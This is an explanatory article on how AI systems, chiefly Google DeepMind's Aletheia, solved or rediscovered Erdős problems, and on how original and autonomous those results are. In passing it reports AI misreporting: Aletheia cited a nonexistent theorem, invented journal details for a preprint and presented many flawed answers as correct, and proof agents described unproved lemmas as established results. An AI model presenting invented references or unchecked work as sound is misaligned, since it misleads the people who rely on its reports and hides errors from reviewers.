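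Before the team published this, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, two AI enthusiasts in their early twenties, thought they had solved the problem with GPT-5.2 Pro. Barreto posted the proof on Bloom's site early on Christmas morning 2025, writing that, as far as they knew, this was the first time a language model had fully autonomously resolved an Erdős problem that people had not. A few hours later, another user pointed to the 1977 paper. Barreto conceded the mistake and asked everyone on the site to search the literature more carefully, adding that it was "quite gut-wrenching" to have made this mistake twice (Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026)).

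The Google DeepMind team, which knew of the paper through Aletheia, made the correction. The run had ended on 9 December, but the team was holding back the results until it had checked them all. If it had posted the reference right away, Barreto would probably not have announced the proof. Barreto also co-wrote the paper on the 700 problems.

### Problem 591: colouring an infinite order

Problem 591 concerns *ordinals*, which describe the patterns of ordered lists that may continue past infinity. The ordinal $\omega$ is the pattern of 1, 2, 3 and so on. Putting infinitely many copies of that list end to end gives $\omega^2$, and repeating the step gives $\omega^3$, $\omega^4$ and eventually $\omega^\omega$. The ordinal in the problem, $\omega^{\omega^2}$, is the first ordinal after all the finite powers of $\omega^\omega$.

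Erdős considered a list with this pattern in which every two points are joined by a red or blue link. He asked whether it must contain either three points with only blue links among them or a set with only red links that has the same pattern as the whole list. If no such three points exist, Ramsey's theorem gives an infinite red set, but that set might have only the pattern $\omega$. For other ordinals, the answer is yes for $\omega^2$, no for $\omega^3$ and every higher finite power, and yes for $\omega^\omega$. The first case in doubt after that was $\omega^{\omega^2}$.

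According to Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 591*, Carl Darby and Rene Schipperus independently proved that the answer is yes. Darby mentioned the result in a 1999 paper but never published the proof. Schipperus published a more general theorem in 2010, which covers $\omega^{\omega^\beta}$ whenever $\beta$ is a power of $\omega$ or a sum of two such powers. Aletheia observed that $\beta = 2$ qualifies because $2 = 1 + 1$ and $1 = \omega^0$.

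Aletheia then added, without being asked, that the answer becomes no if the blue set must have five points instead of three. This is true, and Jean Larson published a proof in 2000, but Aletheia's argument for it was invalid. Feng and colleagues left it out. The error didn't affect the main answer, but a reader who trusted the whole output because the citation was sound would have accepted a bad proof.

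### Problem 705: links of length one

Finitely many points in the plane form a network when every two points exactly one unit apart are linked. The points are coloured so that linked points have different colours. A well-known network of seven points needs four colours. It contains two rhombuses, each made of two equilateral triangles that share a side, so it is full of triangles. Erdős asked whether there is a number $k$ such that three colours are always enough when every loop has at least $k$ links.

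They are not, for any $k$. For any chosen length, Paul O'Donnell constructed a network of this kind that needs four colours and has no loops shorter than that length. The construction is in O'Donnell's 1999 doctoral dissertation at Rutgers University, which Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 705* also cites. A two-part article followed in 2000. Such networks are hard to build even for small $k$. An example from the late 1970s that avoids only triangles and loops of four has 6,448 points, although people later found much smaller triangle-free ones.

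Aletheia cited O'Donnell correctly. The rest of its answer consisted of obvious points, including that a number greater than $k$ is at least $k$ and that four is not at most three.

### Problem 992: points that spread unevenly

For an increasing sequence of whole numbers $x_1, x_2, \dots$ and a real number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the *discrepancy* $D(N)$ measures how unevenly the fractional parts of $\alpha x_1, \dots, \alpha x_N$ (the parts after the decimal point) are spread between 0 and 1. If they were spread perfectly evenly, an interval of length 0.3 would contain $0.3N$ of them. $D(N)$ is the largest difference, over all intervals, between the actual count and the count that a perfectly even spread would give.

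For points chosen at random, the discrepancy is never much larger than $\sqrt{N \log\log N}$. Erdős asked in 1964 whether every sequence has a discrepancy nearly this small for almost all $\alpha$. The weaker of two bounds he proposed was $\sqrt N$ times a factor that grows more slowly than any fixed power of $\log N$.

István Berkes and Walter Philipp showed in 1994 that even this is false. They found a sequence whose discrepancy, for almost all $\alpha$, is at least a constant times $\sqrt{N\log N}$ for infinitely many $N$. The extra factor of $\sqrt{\log N}$ is a fixed power of $\log N$, so both of Erdős's bounds fail. Aletheia gave the right reference and explained it, but Feng and colleagues deleted the explanation because they thought it was more detailed than necessary.

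### Problem 1105: colourings without a rainbow

Problem 1105 has two parts, both from a 1975 paper by Erdős, Miklós Simonovits and Vera Sós. Every pair among $n$ points is joined by a coloured link, and a cycle or path is called *rainbow* if all its links have different colours. The first part is to find the largest number of colours that can be used without creating a rainbow cycle on $k$ points. The second is the same problem for a rainbow path on $k$ points.

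For triangles, number the points and give each link the number of its lower end as its colour. This uses $n-1$ colours, and every triangle has two links of the same colour at its lowest point. Erdős and the two co-authors conjectured that for cycles on $k$ points the maximum is

$$\left(\frac{k-2}{2} + \frac{1}{k-1}\right)n,$$

up to an error that stays bounded as $n$ grows. This gives about $n$ colours for triangles and $\tfrac43n$ for cycles of four. Juan José Montellano-Ballesteros and Victor Neumann-Lara determined the exact number for every cycle in 2005, which confirms the conjecture.

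For paths, the conjecture gave an exact formula, which Long-Tu Yuan proved in a 2021 preprint. For a path on five points, for example, the maximum is $n$. You can reach it by giving different colours to the $n-1$ links at one chosen point and one further colour to all the other links. A path on five points has four links, of which at most two touch the chosen point, so at least two have the same colour.

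Bloom's page already mentioned Yuan's result, so only the paper on cycles was new to the site. Aletheia summarized both papers but invented publication details for Yuan's, which had not appeared in a journal. Yuan's preprint is real and proves what Aletheia said it does, but the false journal reference wrongly implies that referees had examined the proof.

### How a list of open problems misses published answers

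Sometimes a paper is nearly impossible to find by searching for the question it answers. Problem 515, for which GPT-5 found a published answer, asks whether every function $f$ that is differentiable on the whole complex plane and is not a polynomial must have a path to infinity along which the integral of $|f|^{-\lambda}$ is finite for every $\lambda > 0$. The answer follows from a 1984 theorem about integrals of $e^{-F}$, where $F$ belongs to a broad class called subharmonic functions. Taking $F = \lambda\log|f|$ gives the integral in the problem. Bubeck and colleagues point out that the 1984 paper mentions neither Erdős nor the problem, and that an ordinary web search would miss it because of its vocabulary.

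A solution may also need a small extra step. For Problem 750, GPT-5 found a 1982 paper by Erdős, András Hajnal and Endre Szemerédi about networks that need infinitely many colours. In their examples, nearly all of any $m$ points can be split into two groups with no links inside either group. The problem asks for a set of nearly half the points with no links among them, and GPT-5 supplied the extra step of taking the larger group.

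Among Aletheia's five, Problem 992 is the most similar to Problem 515, since the title of Berkes and Philipp's paper mentions trigonometric and Walsh series but not "discrepancy". The answers to problems 591 and 705 were overlooked partly because they were in theses and unpublished manuscripts, though both had been mentioned publicly. UCSD's *Ordinal Ramsey*, a page in another online list of Erdős problems, credits Darby and Larson with a result for $\omega^{\omega^2}$ and blue sets of four points, which is stronger than what Problem 591 asks for. Kupavskii (2013) wrote in a conference abstract that O'Donnell had answered Erdős's question in Problem 705. The title of the 2005 paper on cycles, "An anti-Ramsey theorem on cycles", uses the standard name for the subject of Problem 1105.

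So specialists knew some of these answers, but nobody had told Bloom. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that most Erdős problems are isolated questions whose solutions have no wider implications. A solution to an obscure one is rarely worth a journal article or cited by others, so few people have a reason to report it. A language model can check the whole list in one go, and it can start from a problem's statement instead of having to guess the right search phrase.

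### Problem 75: a correct answer that did not count

Aletheia also found an answer to Problem 75 in the literature, but the team dropped it from the count because the wording Bloom had copied from Erdős lacked the condition that the network have only $\aleph_1$ points. Without that condition, the problem is only whether there is a network that needs $\aleph_1$ colours and has, in every large finite piece of $n$ points, more than $n^{1-\varepsilon}$ points with no links between them.

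Aletheia's solution uses Chris Lambie-Hanson's theorem that a network can need $\aleph_1$ colours while the number of colours its finite pieces need grows as slowly as one likes. Aletheia chose a network in which a piece with $n$ points needs at most $\log_2\log_2 n + 3$ colours. The points of the most common colour have no links among them, and there are at least

$$\frac{n}{\log_2\log_2 n + 3}$$

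of them. For $n = 2^{64}$ this is a ninth of all the points. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the question requires only about one in 84.

Bloom's page also listed a harder version, in which the unlinked points must make up a fixed share of every finite piece. A different internal Google model answered it. The network in its answer has a point for every pair $(x, y)$ with $x < y$ from a huge ordered set, and it links $(x, y)$ to $(y, z)$. Given any $n$ of these points, we toss a coin to put each element of the ordered set in group 1 or group 2, then keep the pairs whose first element is in group 1 and whose second is in group 2. On average, this keeps a quarter of the $n$ pairs. No two kept pairs are linked, because the shared element $y$ would have to be in both groups.

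The proof that this network needs $\aleph_1$ colours had an invalid step. Feng and colleagues repaired it by assuming the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets that the usual axioms can neither prove nor refute. They then found essentially the same argument in the 1982 paper by Erdős, Hajnal and Szemerédi, which the model had not cited. They had difficulty telling from the logs whether the model had rediscovered the argument or copied it.

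The network of pairs answers this question only because the wording left out a condition. The network has $2^{\aleph_1}$ points, which is more than $\aleph_1$, so it does not answer what Erdős meant to ask. The 1982 paper that contains the argument also states the problem correctly.

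## How original and how autonomous the four results are

Feng and colleagues describe the four results as "seemingly novel" and "autonomous". A result is novel if nobody had found it before, and autonomous if the AI did the mathematics without human help. Aletheia wrote its proof for Problem 397 without help, but a 2012 exam question was already based on the identity. The golden-ratio theorem that came out of Problem 1051 is new, but people did much of the work.

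*From Solvers to Research*, a survey by Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) of how AI systems contribute to mathematics, treats human contribution and originality as separate questions that each need their own evidence. They point out that checking a proof by computer cannot show whether the result is new or how it was obtained. Barreto's Lean proof for Problem 1051, for example, confirms the theorem but is not evidence on either question.

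The four results have a better claim to autonomy than to originality.

### From nine new results to four

At one stage of their review, Feng and colleagues counted nine new results. By the time they posted their paper on 29 January 2026, five were left: 652, 654, 935, 1040 and 1051. On 5 February they reclassified 935 as a rediscovery because Wouter van Doorn had posted the same construction in November.

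Each result that left the count did so because the team or an outside reader found the mathematics in earlier work, not because of a mistake in its proof. Three of the four that dropped out before January 29 were probably Problems 397, 659 and 1089, whose earlier solutions were found late in the review. Although the team included specialists and consulted others, more than half of the results it had once considered new turned out to be old.

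The abstract for version 3 on the preprint's listing page still gives the earlier count of five new solutions and eight from the literature, although the paper itself now gives four and nine. Feng and colleagues made a similar slip in the March 2026 revision of their paper on Aletheia's design. They left Problem 935 out of the table that rates their results but kept it in a later sentence that rates the same results.

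### The authors' verdicts

Feng and colleagues call their classification "at best, an upper bound on novelty", since further searching can only lower the number of new results. They also find it highly plausible that people discovered all the remaining solutions years ago, perhaps as special cases of more general theorems, and never published them because they seemed unimportant.

In their experience, new work by human mathematicians very rarely repeats old work in this way. They suspect that AI solutions to Erdős problems often do because these solutions are very simple. If a person had found one earlier, it would have attracted no attention, so there may be no paper to find.

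According to the paper, none of the results would make a research paper by itself, and some are at the level of exercises for graduate students who know the literature. It concludes that the right expert could easily have answered any of these open questions. It makes no exception for 1051, though elsewhere it tentatively calls that result "slightly non-trivial" and of mild wider interest.

Even allowing for hindsight, it is hard to dispute that an expert could have solved Problem 652, because Mathialagan had already proved a theorem that gives the answer in a few lines. An older theorem by Erdős and Netanyahu, which Ghosh and Ramachandran cite, supports the same claim for Problem 1040. It shows that if a connected set (one that is all in one piece) has a transfinite diameter between 0 and 1, the region where the polynomial is small always contains a disc whose radius depends only on the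 transfinite diameter.

The main idea of Aletheia's counterexample is to use a set in two distant pieces. A polynomial with one root in each piece is small only on a tiny region, so no disc of a fixed size can fit inside that region. Anyone who wonders why the theorem requires a connected set is likely to try such a set, and Erdős may well have known the idea. Ghosh and Ramachandran call it "quite easy" to construct pairs of sets that settle the question for every transfinite diameter between 0 and 1, though they had seen the AI-assisted example before they wrote this.

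The claim is weaker for Problem 654. The counterexample is short and needs only school mathematics, though finding it still took the idea of putting powers of 2 on one axis and powers of 3 on the other. An expert who spent an afternoon on the 1997 wording might have found the counterexample, or might have tried to prove the conjecture instead.

The amount of computing Aletheia used on Problem 1051 is a rough measure of the problem's difficulty. Harder problems tend to take more, because the agent keeps revising for longer. In February 2026, the team ran Aletheia on First Proof, a set of ten research-level questions from mathematicians' own work, with solutions not yet published. Aletheia answered six, and each answer took more computing than 1051 had. The comparison is loose because the team used newer versions of Gemini for First Proof. But most of those questions were technical lemmas,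 steps on the way to a larger result, so 1051, the most substantial of the four Erdős proofs, seems to have been easier for Aletheia than several ordinary lemmas.

### Google DeepMind's scale of autonomy and significance

In the paper on Aletheia's design, Feng and colleagues propose rating AI-assisted mathematics by a letter for autonomy and a number for significance. They took the idea from the standard levels of automation for self-driving cars.

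The letter H means that people produced the core of the mathematics and the AI's part was minor. C means that both contributed something essential. A, for "essentially autonomous", means that the AI produced the core "without any essential human intervention". The numbers run from 0 to 4:

| Level | Standard | Results on or from Erdős problems |
|---|---|---|
| 0, negligible novelty | Suitable for a contest or as an exercise for PhD students | 652, 654, 1040 |
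| 1, minor novelty | New, but below the standard of a research paper | 1051 |
| 2, publication grade | Publishable in a good refereed journal | The golden-ratio theorem, as a collaboration (C) |
| 3, major advance | Worthy of the five leading general journals | None |
| 4, landmark breakthrough | Important for a generation | None |

Aletheia's four new results all have the letter A, so their full ratings are A0 for 652, 654 and 1040, and A1 for 1051.

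The levels rate a result's significance, so the names of the two lowest are misleading. "Negligible novelty" sounds as if somebody had already solved the problem, but Feng and colleagues left Problem 397 off the scale because its solution was already in the literature. They believe a Level 0 result is new but no harder than an exercise. Problem 654 will no longer belong in the table if somebody finds an earlier solution.

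Feng and colleagues give the Erdős results an A "insofar as" people corrected only minor inaccuracies, so anyone who considers a correction major has a reason to reject the rating.

The letter also depends on whether the AI's proof is a whole result or a small part of one, so the same routine proof could get an A or an H. Feng and colleagues give an H to two other papers in which the AI improved parts of a longer human argument, partly because the human authors could have supplied those parts themselves. The right expert could also have supplied the answers to 652, 654 and 1040, but these get an A because they are whole results.

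Feng and colleagues rated their own company's system. They acknowledge that AI companies have an incentive to exaggerate, and that mathematicians can also gain publicity by overstating what an AI did for them. The low numbers are easy to believe because Google DeepMind had nothing to gain from them, but the A rating is good publicity for Aletheia and deserves more scrutiny.

### What the logs can and cannot show

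A proof can be new to its readers and still come from something the model has read. For the rediscoveries, the team searched the logs of Aletheia's reasoning for the earlier solution. The logs record which pages the agent opened, so if the solution doesn't appear in them, that is good evidence that Aletheia didn't copy it directly during the run.

However, the team could search for Sheffer's blog post only because it knew the post existed. Nobody knows of an earlier full solution to Problems 654, 1040 or 1051, so the team has no title to search for.

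Even when there is a suspected source, Aletheia may have got the argument elsewhere. It may have opened a different page that repeats the argument without naming its source, or the model may have learned the argument in training, either from the initial body of text or in the later stages that taught it to solve problems. Feng and colleagues say they would not be able to detect such learning in training. Because a model can use a remembered argument without mentioning where it came from, a log with no trace of a source is weak evidence that the model never saw it. There is much stronger evidence that the model did see a source when the log keeps returning to closely related work, as with Problem 1089.

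Dates can sometimes rule out training data as a source, as they did for van Doorn's comment and Problem 935. Dates can't do this for the four new results, because the work closest to them is several years to several decades old.

In Problem 652, Aletheia cited a theorem that does not exist, so it was probably working from memory. Its exponents were wrong but gave $\alpha_k$ the same growth rate as Mathialagan's theorem. Aletheia may have half remembered Mathialagan's argument, which starts from the same circles, or it may have mistakenly used the exponents for straight lines and reached the right rate by chance. The second explanation seems more likely, since a model that remembered Mathialagan's theorem could have cited it, as GPT-5.2 Pro did.

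The examples for Problems 654 and 1040 are so short that a model would write much the same thing whether it invented them or remembered them. For Problem 1051, Erdős stated a key intermediate result in a 1975 paper but did not prove it there, so Aletheia could not have copied the proof from that paper. It could have learned the technique from later papers on similar series and products.

Feng and colleagues think that Aletheia's successes in general come from clever technical manipulation or wide knowledge of the literature, rather than what mathematicians would call genuine creativity, though they admit that creativity is subjective. The reduction in Problem 652 clearly draws on the literature, while the other three proofs depend more on manipulation.

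### Has anyone found an earlier solution since February 2026?

Since then, nobody appears to have reported an earlier solution to 654, 1040 or 1051. How strongly this suggests that the results are original depends on who has looked for earlier solutions.

Ramachandran had helped to prove one of the main partial results on Problem 1040 before Aletheia ran. When Ghosh and Ramachandran wrote about the problem in April 2026, they credited the first answer about transfinite diameter to the AI-assisted preprint and named no earlier one. If specialists had known the example as folklore, these two would probably have heard of it.

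Barreto and colleagues reviewed the literature related to Problem 1051 while writing up their stronger theorem, and found no earlier result that covers the whole problem. One of them, Kovač, is a specialist who had not worked on the 700-problem run. Referees then accepted the paper, although they would have been more concerned with checking its theorems than with who first solved the original problem.

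The evidence of originality is weakest for Problem 654. Nobody seems to have published further work on the 1997 wording, so few specialists may have had a reason to look for an earlier counterexample. Feng and colleagues still listed all four results as new in March.

Problem 652 differs from the others because the claim that Aletheia's solution was new was already weak when the paper came out. A 13 February 2026 copy of Bloom's page on the problem credits Mathialagan's theorem and does not mention Aletheia. Bloom had last edited the page on 18 January, 11 days before Feng and colleagues posted their paper. GPT-5.2 Pro's solution was also public before Aletheia's.

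The claim that Aletheia solved Problem 652 first therefore depends on Google DeepMind's internal records from December. Other people also published a solution to Problem 397 before the team did, and the team said it was content to give up priority on that one. It kept 652 in the top category, with an asterisk to show that others had solved it in the meantime. If Mathialagan's theorem counts as a solution to 652, three of the four results are new.

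The public found an earlier source for one of the five announced results within a week, but found none for the other four in the next ten months. This is only weak evidence that the four are original, because the easiest sources to find tend to turn up first, and few people have a reason to keep searching for the origin of an exercise-level proof.

### What people did

People contributed at every stage except the writing of the original proofs. Erdős posed the questions, and Bloom chose which ones to list and often reworded them. The Google DeepMind team chose Bloom's list as the target and built the system that reduced 700 problems to 212 answers. Mathematicians then graded those answers, consulted outside experts and searched the literature. They also decided which readings of the problems Erdős had intended.

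They also edited the four answers before publishing them:

| Problem | What people changed |
|---|---|
| 652 | Replaced a theorem that nobody could find with a real one, corrected the exponents and simplified a limit |
| 654 | Left out a wrong answer for sets with no three points on a line |
| 1040 | Left out a wrong argument about zero area and added a missing justification for the transfinite diameters |
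| 1051 | Published a proof from a later run instead of the December one and corrected some strict inequalities |

Three of Aletheia's four December outputs contained a mathematical error, and one of the five graders rejected the fourth, so none of the four was in a form that every expert would have accepted.

People also rewrote the text of all four. One reason is that Feng and colleagues believe people should always write mathematics papers, even when the AI's work is entirely correct, because an author has to answer for the accuracy of the proofs and for giving proper credit. The outputs were also much wordier than a journal article. The team says the core logic is unchanged, and it committed to publishing the unedited outputs so that readers could check.

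### Who found the proofs?

Mathematicians have described the AI's role in different ways. Barreto and colleagues write that Aletheia "autonomously solved" Problem 1051. Ghosh and Ramachandran write that the preprint settled their question about Problem 1040 "with the help of an AI tool", a phrase that could also describe people using a computer algebra system.

One reason to call the proofs autonomous is that Aletheia received very little input. For Problem 1051, the team's record of the interaction shows a single query, which gave the problem as Erdős and Graham had stated it, and then a correct solution. Nobody suggested a method or broke the problem into steps. The model came up with all the ideas that make the proofs work: the circles around $k$ centers, the powers of 2 and 3 on two axes, the two distant roots, and the argument that a rational sum forces steady growth.

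The corrections added no comparable idea. If a student handed in the same four answers and a supervisor fixed a reference, crossed out a wrong second part and tidied the prose, most mathematicians would still credit the student with the proofs. The fact that someone else chose the questions doesn't change this, since students usually work on problems set for them.

Deep Think also solved Problems 652, 654 and 1051 in the later test without Aletheia's loop, so the success on these three was not a matter of graders finding a lucky proof in a large amount of text. There is no such repetition for 1040.

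The case against calling the results autonomous rests mostly on what counts as solving a problem. A mathematician who announces a proof also vouches for it. Aletheia presented 137 fundamentally flawed answers as correct along with the good ones, and nothing in its output distinguished the four new results from the rest. Without the graders, a reader picking one of the 200 answers at random would have had a 2% chance of getting a new result.

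This objection is right about the run as a whole. Aletheia produced a large number of answers, and people with years of training found four new results among them. Feng and colleagues seem to agree, since they put "Semi-Autonomous" in their paper's title and use "autonomous" only for the individual solutions.

The objection does not change who found the individual arguments, because recognizing a correct proof, however hard, is not the same as writing it. The amount of sorting also depends on the version of the system and on the problems. For First Proof, the team pasted in the questions unchanged and used a prompt fixed in advance to filter the answers and put them in finished form, so nobody had to edit them. Two runs of Aletheia gave 12 answers to six questions. Most of the experts consulted judged nine answers correct, though the experts were split on one of those nine. That rate is far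 higher than in December, but the First Proof questions all had solutions that their authors already knew.

Problem 652 is the hardest of the four to call autonomous. Its proof briefly reduces the problem to one powerful theorem, which Aletheia stated incorrectly. Strictly speaking, there was no valid proof until people replaced the false theorem with a true one. Feng and colleagues count this as correcting constants, which is reasonable because the rest of the argument works with the new exponents and the repair took no new idea. But a human referee would have sent the original back, and the repair was possible only because Pach and Sharir had proved a strong enough theorem.

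For 654 and 1040, people removed wrong answers to other parts of the problem. The remaining proofs were already essentially complete, though the one for 1040 lacked a justification, which was a standard fact. The proof chosen for 1051 came from a later run, which weakens the claim that the December search produced a fully acceptable one, but Aletheia wrote both. These three proofs meet the scale's standard of no essential human intervention. The proof for 652 meets it only if replacing the theorem it mainly relies on counts as a minor correction.

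## How the four compare with other AI solutions of Erdős problems

When Feng and colleagues posted their paper, they knew of eight Erdős problems for which an AI system had produced the first full solution. Aletheia solved two of them, 652 and 1051. The other six were 205, 281, 401, 543, 728 and 729. Those six results are about as significant as Aletheia's four, but since May 2026 AI systems have solved Erdős problems that specialists had worked on for decades.

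### The six other early solutions

Kevin Barreto was partly responsible for four of the six (205, 401, 728 and 729). After their false start with Problem 333, Barreto and Liam Price kept giving batches of Erdős problems to GPT-5.2. They had noticed that the model made little progress when told that a problem was unsolved, so they worded their prompts to make the problems seem easier, Quanta Magazine reports. Price would ask a new chat to check a solution, and repeat this until the solution looked workable. Aletheia's loop does much the same automatically.

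Problem 728, a question about divisibility, was the first success that held up. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), Barreto announced a proof on 4 January. GPT-5.2 Pro had supplied an informal argument, and Harmonic's system Aristotle had translated it into Lean. After a further exchange with GPT-5.2 Pro, Aristotle produced the final proof on 6 January. The paper calls 728 the first recognized Erdős problem that an AI solved autonomously with no earlier solution known. Aletheia's run had ended four weeks before, but its results were still private, whereas anyone could follow the work on 728 on Bloom's site as it happened.

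Barreto stresses that the arguments for all four problems closely follow earlier human ones. The solution to 205 resembles an informal argument that Wouter van Doorn had posted on the problem's page. The solutions to 401, 728 and 729 seem to draw on work by the number theorist Carl Pomerance, who later developed the subject further. In *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, Liu (2026) describes 728 as an open but minor problem that was solved with known methods.

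Problem 281 should probably not be on the list. After the AI solution was announced, people found an earlier solution in the literature, though with a different proof. By the definition Feng and colleagues apply to their own results, 281 is an independent rediscovery, like 397.

Aletheia's solution to Problem 652 is very similar to Barreto's four, since it also applies known work to a question that nobody had connected with it. The proof for 1051 differs a little more from earlier arguments, although Erdős had stated its main step in 1975. Nobody has found an earlier argument that closely resembles the answers to 654 and 1040. In that narrow sense they may be the most original of the early results, but they are also among the easiest.

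### Why Erdős problems suit AI

The main reason, according to Quanta Magazine, is their subject matter. Most are in number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, where language models have done better than in other areas. In *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, Jin, Ke and Sui (2026) searched 32,944 mathematics preprints from March to August 2026 for statements about AI use. AI had made a substantive mathematical contribution to 11.7% of combinatorics papers and 8.0% of number theory papers, compared with 2.2% of papers on partial differential equations. The highest rate was 13.1%, in metric geometry. These figures count only what authors disclosed, and they may partly reflect which fields are more willing to use AI or to admit it.

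The problems vary so much in difficulty that a model at almost any level can solve at least one. Bloom had also put them all in one place. The mathematician Jared Lichtman told Quanta Magazine that Erdős's papers had been scattered until then, and that AI companies saw that the collection could serve as a benchmark.

Until May 2026, most of the new solutions came from hobbyists and students with public models, which surprised Bloom. Price admits to not knowing enough mathematics to check the solutions, and relies on Barreto to help find mathematicians who will. Problem 1196, about sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another, was one that reached experts this way. Barreto and Price published its solution in May with Tao, Lichtman and others.

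### AlphaProof Nexus

In the same month, a different Google DeepMind team reported results from AlphaProof Nexus, an agent that writes its proofs in Lean. *Science* published the work in October. The agent starts from a Lean file that states a theorem and leaves a gap for the proof. Language models fill the gap with code and revise it using Lean's error messages. They can pass smaller steps to AlphaProof, and they share their most promising attempts. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) ran the agent on all 353 statements of Erdős problems then in Google DeepMind's Lean library. The agent proved nine, for a few hundred dollars each.

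One of the nine was Problem 125, which had been open since 1996. Let $A$ be the set of whole numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1, and $B$ the set of those whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. The question is whether, for every large $N$, at least some fixed positive share of the numbers up to $N$ are sums $a + b$ with $a$ in $A$ and $b$ in $B$. Up to $N$, $A$ has about $N^{0.63}$ members and $B$ about $N^{0.5}$, which gives more than enough pairs to cover every number up to $N$, but this count alone does not settle the question.

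The agent showed that the answer is no, using powers of 3 that lie close to powers of 4. For example, $3^5 = 243$ and $4^4 = 256$. The largest member of $A$ below 243 is 121, and the largest member of $B$ below 256 is 85, which gives a sum of 206. The next members of the two sets are 243 and 256, so no number from 207 to 242 is a sum. A similar gap occurs wherever two such powers nearly coincide, and the proof combines gaps at many scales to make the share of sums arbitrarily small for some $N$. The ingredients are as elementary as the powers of 2 and 3 in Aletheia's answer to 654, but the argument has more steps.

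Some of the nine were also better known than anything Aletheia solved. Erdős and Sárközy posed Problem 12 in 1970, and mathematicians had published several papers on it before the agent answered two of its three parts.

The nine are statements, and they belong to seven problems. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, consider four of the seven to be unambiguously resolved: 26, 125, 152 and 846. Bloom's site also lists 741 as solved, although one version of its question remains open. Part of Problem 12 is still open, and the agent proved only a variant of 138.

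### What a Lean check covers

Lean checks every step down to its axioms, so it rejects a proof that relies on a made-up reference. Tsoukalas and colleagues found that in failed attempts, the agent often left a lemma unproved and described it as an established result, although no such result existed. Aletheia had done much the same for 652. Other failed attempts moved the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the problem, and Lean rejected those too.

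Someone still has to check that the Lean statement matches the original problem. The Lean version of Problem 125 at first used *natural density*, the limit of a set's share of the numbers up to $N$ as $N$ grows. Some sets have no such limit. After the agent found a proof for that version, the statement was changed to use *lower density*, which every set has, and the agent had to solve the problem again. It also solved one of the mathematician Ben Green's problems for real-valued functions before Green explained that the intended challenge was the complex-valued case. The team's experts therefore compared each solved Erdős statement with the original question. A Lean check also doesn't show that a proof is new.

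Proofs can also be checked in Lean later. The system in *LeanMarathon* (2026) formalized the theorems it targeted in the golden-ratio paper on Problem 1051, producing 8,513 lines of Lean with no gaps. Kovač's list does not include this verification. Aristotle had failed on the same paper after tens of hours.

### The unit distance conjecture

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture far more important than any of these four. Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that for any fixed $\delta > 0$, the number stays below $n^{1+\delta}$ once $n$ is large. The model found that for some fixed $\delta > 0$, arbitrarily large sets of $n$ points have more than $n^{1+\delta}$ such pairs.

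Aletheia's short counterexample for 654 also concerns distances in the plane, but few people seem to have worked on that question. Mathematicians generally believed the unit distance conjecture and had written many papers about it. The construction that refutes it uses tools from algebraic number theory, a distant field, in a way that nobody had successfully applied to the problem.

The mathematician Tim Gowers wrote that if a person had submitted the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, he would have recommended acceptance without hesitation. He thought no earlier AI proof had come close to that standard. Other mathematicians improved the result within weeks. Bloom and three others used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, about sums and products of real numbers. None of Aletheia's four proofs has had that kind of influence, although the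 proof of Problem 1051 led to a stronger theorem.

OpenAI disclosed much less about its failures than Feng and colleagues had. It said it had tested the model on "a collection of Erdős problems", according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, but did not give the number of attempts. The paper listed only "OpenAI" as its author. Hulick (2026) writes in *An AI math breakthrough sparks calls for new guardrails* that the result is correct but challenges mathematicians' norms for checking proofs, crediting ideas and keeping research open.

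In August OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026), in which its model Astra settled three more Erdős problems (146, 180 and 183). Problem 183 is about colouring the links between points with $k$ colours. Astra showed that the largest number of points possible without a single-coloured triangle grows faster than exponentially in $k$. OpenAI put the cost at under $2,000 per problem, but Willison (2026) noted that the company did not say how many other problems it had spent that much on without success. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi records that Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, confirmed that the company had tried other major problems and failed.

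### FrontierMath Erdős

Terence Tao complained about this habit in a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians: "Successes are announced and failures are not." In response, the research group Epoch AI and Thomas Bloom built a benchmark called FrontierMath Erdős. Bloom had earlier criticized using the whole website to measure AI progress, because so many of its problems were obscure and had easy solutions. For the benchmark, he chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026, looking for the hardest and most interesting. Any solution had to be good enough to publish in a high-level journal if a person had found it.

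By the team's own judgement, none of Aletheia's four answers would meet that condition. In August, Bloom estimated that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this standard, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*.

Each model gets one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures, or 3%. Claude Fable 5, Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved none.

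One of the two was Problem 74, about networks in which any finite piece can be split into two groups of points, with no links inside either group, after deleting a few links. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that such a network could still need infinitely many colours to give linked points different colours, however few deletions its pieces required. GPT-6 Astra showed that three colours are enough if the number of deletions grows slowly enough with the size of the piece. It also solved Problem 126 by proving that the sums of pairs from any $n$ whole numbers have many different prime factors between them.

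The same model solved three more problems, including Problem 1, with larger budgets and repeated attempts. Erdős called Problem 1 "perhaps my first serious problem" and dated it to 1931. It concerns sets of $n$ whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. For powers of 2, the largest number is $2^{n-1}$, or half of $2^n$. Erdős conjectured that the largest number can never be less than some fixed fraction of $2^n$, and the best known sets had brought it down to 0.22 of $2^n$. GPT-6 Astra disproved this by showing that the fraction can be as small as one likes.

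These results are also less likely than Aletheia's to repeat forgotten work, because an old answer is much less likely to stay hidden when many specialists have worked on the problem. In six attempts at Problem 74, GPT-6 Astra found what seem to be three different proofs. A model repeating a remembered proof would probably have given the same one each time. Adamczewski and Bloom still caution that a solution to a famous problem may make only a small change to existing methods, and that experts need time to judge whether it does.

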